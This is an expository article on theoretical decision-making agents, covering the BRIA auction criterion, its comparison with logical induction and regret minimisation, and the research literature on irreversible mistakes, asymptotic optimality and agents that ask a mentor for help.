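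We can check both conditions by tracking the hypotheses' wealth. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so its wealth never falls below zero. The total of the winning bids can therefore exceed the total rewards by no more than the allowances paid out. For an infinite list of hypotheses, the allowances add up to about 1.64/n on day n, or about 12.3 over the first 1,000 days. The agent's estimates therefore exceed its rewards by an average of at most 0.0123 a day over that period, and at most 0.00003 a day over the first million days. Unlike the logical induction criterion, the auction provides a useful guarantee after a specific number of days. However, it limits only how far the agent's rewards fall short of its estimates, and the rewards themselves could still be low.

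For coverage, consider a hypothesis that outpromises the agent infinitely often. If it stopped winning auctions, its allowance would eventually give it at least 1, enough for any bid, and it would win the next time it outpromised the agent. So it wins infinitely often, and the days it wins are its test set. On any day when it outpromises the agent but loses the auction, it must have less than 1. Its total allowance grows without limit, so its total losses in the tests by those days must also grow without limit.

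The size of the allowance involves a trade-off, which Oesterheld discusses in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). Larger allowances let a good hypothesis outbid its rivals sooner, but they also allow more bad choices. Suppose hypothesis 10 has never won and needs 0.5 to outbid its rivals. With an allowance of 1/(100n), it would take about 3 × 10^21 days to accumulate that much. Replacing n with √n shortens the wait to about 660 days, but raises the limit on the agent's average overestimation during the first 1,000 days from about 0.012 to 0.10.

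### How much computing does the auction need?

A computer can't run infinitely many hypotheses on one day, so it can give all but finitely many of them no allowance until some later day and ignore them until then. Each day, it only has to run the finitely many hypotheses that have started receiving an allowance and find the highest bid.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this takes barely more time than running a single hypothesis. If every hypothesis takes at most a constant times g(t) steps on day t, the auction can run in a constant times g(t) × q(t) steps, where q grows as slowly as we like. For example, q could be ln ln t, which is still below 5 on day 10^50. LIA is much slower. In the interview, Oesterheld attributes this to its search for a fixed point.

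The extra factor is unavoidable. Suppose a BRIA ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses and, on infinitely many days, had at least two options and an estimate below 1. One hypothesis could then run the agent's program on each of those days, recommend an option the agent does not choose, and promise a reward of 1. It would outpromise the agent infinitely often without ever being tested, so the agent would not cover it. A logical inductor has to be slower than its traders for a similar reason.

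### What the criterion guarantees

A BRIA's most direct guarantee covers options with a provable minimum reward. If each day a fast program can identify an option and a number Lₜ such that the option always yields at least Lₜ, then in the long run the BRIA's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. Because the option always yields what the hypothesis promises, that promise can exceed the agent's own estimate on only finitely many days, and the agent must earn what it estimates.

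In the problem of the $5 and $10 bills, a BRIA therefore takes the $10 on nearly every day. In Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, it learns to take only one box, because that choice reliably comes with the large prize.

The guarantee also protects a BRIA from losing money indefinitely when it could walk away, but only in the limit, as with a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues note that von Neumann and Morgenstern supported expected utility theory in 1944 with an argument analogous to the ban on Dutch books.

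Another theorem covers payoffs that are computable but look random, such as the digits of π. The payoffs count as random with a given mean if no program within the agent's time limit can pick out in advance an infinite set of days on which their average differs from that mean. A BRIA with such an option earns at least the mean in the long run. The payoffs have to look random to the agent as well as to its faster hypotheses, because the agent chooses the test days. If it could predict the digits, it could test the bet on π only when the digit was 0 and reject a good hypothesis on biased evidence.

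### Two such agents in a game

Game theory is a hard case for ideals defined as a particular agent rather than by a criterion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that two AIXI agents can't correctly model each other, because AIXI is outside the class of environments it can consider. A BRIA is also too slow to be one of its own hypotheses, but its guarantees don't require any hypothesis to model the environment correctly.

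Suppose two BRIAs play the prisoner's dilemma every day. Each earns 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Defecting guarantees at least 1/3, so each BRIA must earn at least 1/3 on average in the long run if its list includes a few simple hypotheses.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, which they call a folk theorem. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes nearly constant cooperation. The construction works as follows:

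1. Both agents always estimate 0.5.
2. On a random 90% of days, they both cooperate and earn 2/3. They therefore average at least 0.6, so they don't overestimate.
3. On the other days, one of them tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5, while the other defects.
4. A tested hypothesis earns at most 1/3, so its record falls by at least 1/6 in each test.

This relies on a weakness in the criterion, which lets an agent choose which days count as tests. The hypothesis "cooperate, promise 0.6" would keep its promise on 90% of days, but the agent can reject it by testing it only when the other agent defects. The two agents must also coordinate their test days. The theorem therefore shows that BRIAs can cooperate, but not that they usually will.

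In the interview, Oesterheld argues that two agents running exact copies of the auction would learn to cooperate. When a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins one auction, its copy wins the other, so both agents defect and earn 1/3. If the winning hypothesis recommends cooperating, they each earn 2/3. The argument fails if hypotheses can use information that differs between the agents, such as random numbers. In Oesterheld's experiments with relatively simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. In other versions of the theory, BRIAs converge to a Nash equilibrium under additional assumptions, and Oesterheld was still unsure which result is more representative.

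### How does the theory compare with logical induction?

In both theories, a reasoner meets the criterion if no rival from a permitted class has lasting success against it.

| Part | Logical induction | BRIA theory |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output | Prices for sentences | One choice and one estimate |
| Rivals | Fast traders | Fast hypotheses |
| A rival disagrees by | Buying or selling at the listed price | Promising more than the agent's estimate |
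| Evidence | Sentences that the deductive process publishes | Rewards of the options taken |
| The reasoner fails if | A trader's gains are unlimited and its losses limited | It overestimates, or keeps rejecting a hypothesis whose record does not fall without limit |

In both theories, rivals can specialise. A trader may bet only on digits of π, and a hypothesis may promise 0 except on every 10,000th day.

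A trader may wait indefinitely for a proof to settle its bet, whereas a BRIA always learns its reward before the next decision. This assumption leaves the problem of delay out of the theory, and it is a strong one when rewards depend on hard calculations. For example, settling the bet on π on day 300 would require its 2^300th binary digit, which no known method could compute.

A BRIA also has to give up more than LIA to explore. LIA can give an untried trader a tiny amount of money, which lets the trader show that it trades well while hardly affecting prices. But an agent can't follow a recommendation only slightly. Oesterheld compares this with receiving advice. We can ignore someone's predictions and still find out whether they were right, but if we ignore advice to exercise more, we never find out whether it was good.

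This makes a BRIA a poor source of probabilities. Suppose that each day it must state a probability p that the next remote binary digit of π is 1, and that its reward is 1 minus the squared error. Stating 50% always earns 0.75, while stating 90% earns 0.59 on average. If a hypothesis recommends 90% and promises 0.8, it promises more than the agent's own estimates, which stay near 0.75, so the agent has to keep testing it. The agent states 50% on nearly all days but 90% infinitely often, so its probabilities don't converge, whereas a logical inductor's do.

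The criterion also doesn't connect the probabilities of related sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could imply the kinds of coherence that logical inductors have. An agent could run a prediction market for its beliefs alongside an auction for its actions. But if the market's beliefs determined which actions the agent tried, wrong beliefs about actions it didn't try could again go uncorrected.

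### How does it compare with minimising regret?

Research on learning to make decisions usually uses a different standard. Suppose you don't know how to play chess, and 10 people advise you on every move. Your *regret* towards one of them is how much better you would have done by always following that person's advice. You meet the standard if your average regret towards every adviser approaches zero or less. If one adviser is a grandmaster, you must eventually do at least as well as they do.

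Measuring regret requires a definite payoff for each rejected option, calculated on the assumption that the agent's choice does not affect the payoffs. The BRIA criterion does not require these hypothetical payoffs. The assumption is reasonable when the environment does not react to the agent, and low regret is then a demanding standard with known rates of convergence, but it may mean very little when the environment predicts the agent.

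Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with two options that always give the same reward, ¼ + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses the first option. Switching options on any given day would make no difference, so every agent has zero regret. But an agent that always takes the first option gets ¾ a day, and one that always takes the second gets ¼. The auction has no randomness, so p is 1 whenever it takes the first option. The promise in the hypothesis "take the first option, promise ¾" is therefore always accurate, and the agent has to get ¾ on average.

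Regret minimisers often need to randomise, using a source that the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always do this in practice. To predict such an agent, an adversary would need its source code, the exact state of its random number generator and every sensor input. But they object that a theory of choice should not depend on such facts. Randomising also does not fix the example above, since an agent can have zero regret there whatever it does.

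### Planning beyond today's reward

A BRIA will take a box that gives a slightly higher reward today even if doing so lowers its rewards for the next thousand days. If the task comes in separate episodes, one can treat each complete plan for an episode as a single option and apply the existing theory, but a single endless task is harder to handle.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggests having hypotheses estimate the total future reward, discounted by 10% per day. The winner of an auction would then receive its payment gradually, as the rewards arrived. But a hypothesis with a plan for the next 100 days might lose control on day 50 to a bad hypothesis that the agent has to explore. The hypothesis with the plan would have to lower its bid to allow for this, so the agent might never try the plan. Oesterheld had not worked out this version in detail.

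Another approach is to sell control of a whole plan in one auction, but the rules must then either allow or forbid later takeovers. Suppose a plan pays 0.9 or 0.3, depending on a coin toss halfway through, so it is worth 0.6 at the start. If a rival can take over the plan by paying slightly more than the original bid, it will do so only after a favourable toss. The original bidder then gets back about what it paid after a favourable toss and 0.3 after an unfavourable one. It would lose money on average by bidding more than about 0.3, so the agent may choose a plan worth 0.4 instead. Competition among rivals could solve this by pushing the resale price up towards 0.9. If the rules forbid takeovers, a hypothesis that becomes rich early could buy control of very long plans at low prices, and its competitors might never get a chance to show they can do better.

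## Is good behaviour in the limit enough for an agent that acts?

Good behaviour in the limit is not enough for an agent that can make irreversible mistakes. A forecaster that errs for a million days can still become accurate, since the theorems of arithmetic do not depend on its early forecasts. But an agent's early actions affect how much reward it can get later. If it breaks something vital on its first day, it may get no reward even if all its later choices are perfect.

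### The cost of one mistake

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) gives an example with two states, which we can call "working" and "broken". In the working state, action *a* gives a reward of 1 each day and leaves the state unchanged. Action *b* leads to the broken state, where the reward is 0 for ever, whatever the agent does. In a second possible world, the effects of *a* and *b* are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, and it can find out only by acting.

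Suppose the agent takes b on the first day with probability q, and that the fatal action earns nothing. Compared with always taking the safe action, the agent loses on average at least qT over T days in the first world and at least (1 − q)T in the mirror image. These losses add up to at least T, so in one of the two worlds the agent loses at least T/2 on average, which is 500,000 over a million days.

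The agent's regret here is how much less total reward it earns than the best policy would if both started on the first day. No agent can make its average regret per day approach zero in both of Kosoy's worlds.

By other standards, the broken agent succeeds. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as the best policy could from the agent's current position. Once the agent is broken, it earns 0, but so would the best policy, so the agent is optimal from the second day on. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and suspect that no theory of learning can avoid it when there are states an agent can't leave. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) makes the same point with an agent that destroys itself on its first step.

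The BRIA criterion has the same weakness. The auction from the last section meets it in every environment, including one where every option has given a reward of 0 since the second day.

### Can an agent become optimal in every environment?

Lattimore and Hutter study all deterministic environments that a program can compute. They measure an agent's prospects by a weighted average of its future rewards. With *geometric discounting*, for example, each step might count 90% as much as the one before. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between its prospects and the best available ones approaches zero. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all steps so far approaches zero, which allows serious mistakes to continue as long as they become rare.

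No deterministic program can meet even the weak version. Given the agent's program, we can write an environment that runs it, gives a reward of 0 for the action the program chooses and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The gap is then always 1. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a program with a source of random numbers could be weakly optimal, but they think it unlikely.

The strong version is out of reach even for an uncomputable agent, if the agent does not randomise and a program can compute the discounting. Take the 90% discount and two actions, "up", which pays ½, and "down", which pays 0:

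1. At the start of three "downs" in a row, the agent's prospects are at most 0.36, compared with 0.5 for always choosing "up". A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some day.
2. Now change the environment after that day, so that the third "down" in a row pays 1, as does every "down" after it.
3. The agent never makes such a run, so it never notices the change. Its prospects stay at 0.5 or less, while a policy of always choosing "down" is worth 0.81.

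The weak version allows an agent to keep checking for such changes. Whether any agent can meet it depends on how far ahead the agent looks. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct an uncomputable agent that meets it. The agent lists all the environments in the class and usually follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. But on step k it has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k steps. With natural logarithms, these bursts take up only about 100 of the first million steps.

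If the agent's horizon instead grows in proportion to its age, the agent may have to check for rewards that appear only after a run of "downs" as long as its life so far. Such checks would take a fixed share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent is even weakly optimal for one discount function of this kind.

The construction is computable, apart from its random numbers, if it is restricted to a class of environments that a program can list and compute. Deterministic environments with finitely many states and rational rewards are one such class. The guarantee still sets no day by which the agent must behave well, and no finite record of the agent's behaviour can test it.

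### Why such an agent tries everything

Later work found agents that meet the strong version by randomising. One of them, Inq, explores with a probability that approaches zero, so its expected prospects approach the best available. But it never rules out exploring again, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this is dangerous.

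The argument applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities, and it assumes that the agent's prospects in the real environment never approach receiving the maximum possible reward for ever. Suppose that some situation keeps recurring, and that the agent tries a certain plan there only n times. There is a computable environment that behaves like the real one until the plan's next trial, and then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent cannot tell the two apart before that trial, so it would never make the trial in the other environment and would miss the reward. To be asymptotically optimal in both, it has to try the plan infinitely often.

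This applies to every plan a program can carry out, including destructive ones. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving 1,000 trials is about 0.004%. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test that idea, though he never did.

The theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually stops having recurring chances to cause it. (A weakly optimal agent might keep having such chances, but ever more rarely.) Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to reach that state.

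Asymptotic optimality is therefore too lenient about past mistakes and too demanding about exploration. Researchers have four main ways round the problem:

| Approach | What it takes for granted | Does a computable program provably meet the criterion? | Bound for finite time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude irreversible environments | The agent can recover from every mistake | Yes | Yes |
| Ask an advisor | The advisor avoids fatal actions | Yes | Yes |
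| Judge by expected regret under a prior | The prior is reasonable | Yes, for a finite list of environments | Yes, on average over the prior |
| Accept a limit-computable agent | All players share one oracle | No | No |

### Excluding irreversible mistakes

The most common approach is to assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. One version requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state, which excludes the broken state. Another restarts the agent at regular intervals. If an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent then returns to the working state, the agent in the two-state example loses at most 100 in total, however long it runs.

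*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) calculates an unavoidable loss of this kind. Each episode begins with a choice among several actions, and all but one lead to a "cemetery" state that gives no reward for the rest of the episode. With ten actions and episodes of 100 steps, every algorithm loses at least 250 in reward on average in the worst case over ten or more episodes. An agent that tries the actions in turn loses at most 900, and nothing more after it finds the right one.

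An agent loses some reward while it learns, even when it can return to any state. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) constructs pairs of such environments in which any algorithm with low regret in one has at least a certain amount of regret in the other. This amount grows with the number of states times the number of actions, but it is finite and explicit.

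Asymptotic optimality is a much better standard when an agent can recover from its mistakes. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the agent's regret grows more slowly than time if the environment allows recovery and the discounting meets a mild condition.

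Without recovery, even an agent that knows its environment can have regret that grows in proportion to time, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose it can earn 0.6 a step for ever, or earn 1 a step for ten steps and then 0.5 a step for ever. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, the second option has a discounted average of about 0.83 a step, so the agent takes it. After a million steps, it has earned nearly 100,000 less than it could have.

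These results follow the same pattern as logical induction, with a criterion, a program and a proof, and they often add useful rates. But they don't cover environments outside the permitted class. Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed for recoverable environments may fail catastrophically in a real one, because its designers assumed catastrophe couldn't happen.

### Asking an advisor

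Kosoy allows for irreversible mistakes but lets the agent hand any decision to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The advisor can be far from expert, and if every action is safe, one that chooses at random is good enough.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. It draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list, which makes the action safe under all of them. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It also drops any hypothesis whose probability has become very low.

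In the two-state example, the agent delegates on the first day because each action is fatal under one of the hypotheses. The advisor takes action a, which it could not do in the mirror-image world, so the agent rules that world out. The agent takes a from then on and loses nothing.

Kosoy's bound on the average loss per step shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Here γ is the discount factor per step, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the agent's horizon, the number of steps it cares about. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the average loss falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the total number of delegations rises about tenfold.

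The bound is explicit except for one constant, but it is weak. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, the advisor takes the best action at least 10% of the time, and Kosoy's measure of the loss from repairable mistakes is 1. Even if the unspecified constant is only 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 55 million steps. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

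*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction to finitely many states. A real agent may never meet exactly the same state twice, so the agent in this paper checks whether a new state is close to one where it has already asked for help. If not, it asks a mentor and copies the answer; otherwise, it follows an ordinary learning algorithm. This assumes that an action the mentor would take in one state is nearly as good in a similar state.

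Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor, who need not be optimal, when both start from the same state. If an agent enters a permanently bad state on its first step while the mentor enters a good one, the agent's regret is therefore T − 1. They prove that their agent's average regret approaches zero, and that it asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

The rate depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a state. With n numbers, the bounds on regret and on requests for help over T steps both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps if n is 1, and about four million times as many if n is 10. The agent must also measure the distance between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues do not consider their algorithm ready for practical use.

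Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for a much larger class of environments, including every one with computable probabilities. Mentee asks its mentor for help more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. They prove that the probability of asking approaches zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. They don't give a time by which this must happen, and a broken agent again meets the guarantee, because a mentor who took over in the broken state would also earn nothing. The mentor makes exploration safe, but Mentee can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

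They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where about a fifth of the squares were traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. On average it scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

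### Judging by a prior

Without an advisor, an agent can avoid a trap only if it has some reason to suspect one. If the designer gives a 99% prior probability to the world where b is fatal, the agent takes a, and its expected regret over T days is 1% of T. If the two worlds are equally likely, every agent's expected regret is at least T/2, so we can't blame the agent for it.

One standard is therefore to do as well as any policy on average over the prior. If the list of environments and the number of steps are both finite, a program can meet this standard exactly by searching through all possible plans. Expected regret under a prior also limits regret in each environment on the list. If there are N equally likely environments, the regret in any one of them is at most N times the average. Kosoy uses this step to derive a worst-case bound.

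A Bayesian agent of this kind can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other has a prior probability of ½ of always giving 0, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59 on average, which beats 0.5. But if the agent tries it on step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying and won't find out if the action starts to give 1 on step 150.

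Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given the danger of trying everything. But it makes the agent's success depend on its prior, and an agent with the 99% prior still loses everything if the other world is real. If the prior covers all computable environments, the ideal is again AIXI, which no program can compute.

### Accepting an agent that no program computes

Another response keeps the demand for eventual optimality but drops the requirement that a computable program meet it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) does this for several agents that must learn about one another. Two AIXI agents cannot model each other correctly, so the paper constructs a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class itself.

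They use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when the program itself consults the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more than 50% likely to print "α", then prints "β" if the answer is yes and "α" if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, and the program prints each symbol half the time. The definition allows this because it lets the oracle randomise when the probability is exactly at the threshold. This resembles the market's price of 50 cents for χ, and the proof that such oracles exist also uses a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

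Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and Wyeth and colleagues use one to define limit-computable agents based on Thompson sampling. In any computable game, each agent's probability of playing close to a best response to the others approaches 1. The agents need not know the rules at the start, or even that other players exist. Lattimore and Hutter's environment, which rewards only the action the agent did not choose, does not contradict this result, because a computable environment cannot run an agent that no program computes.

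The players must all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

The result also offers little protection from irreversible mistakes. It compares each agent with the best response from its current position, so an agent in the broken state still meets the standard. Given Kosoy's two worlds and no reason to favour either, Thompson sampling picks one at random, so it takes the fatal action half the time. A real program that approximates such an agent must also act on its current guess about what the agent would do, and it has no way to check whether that guess is close.
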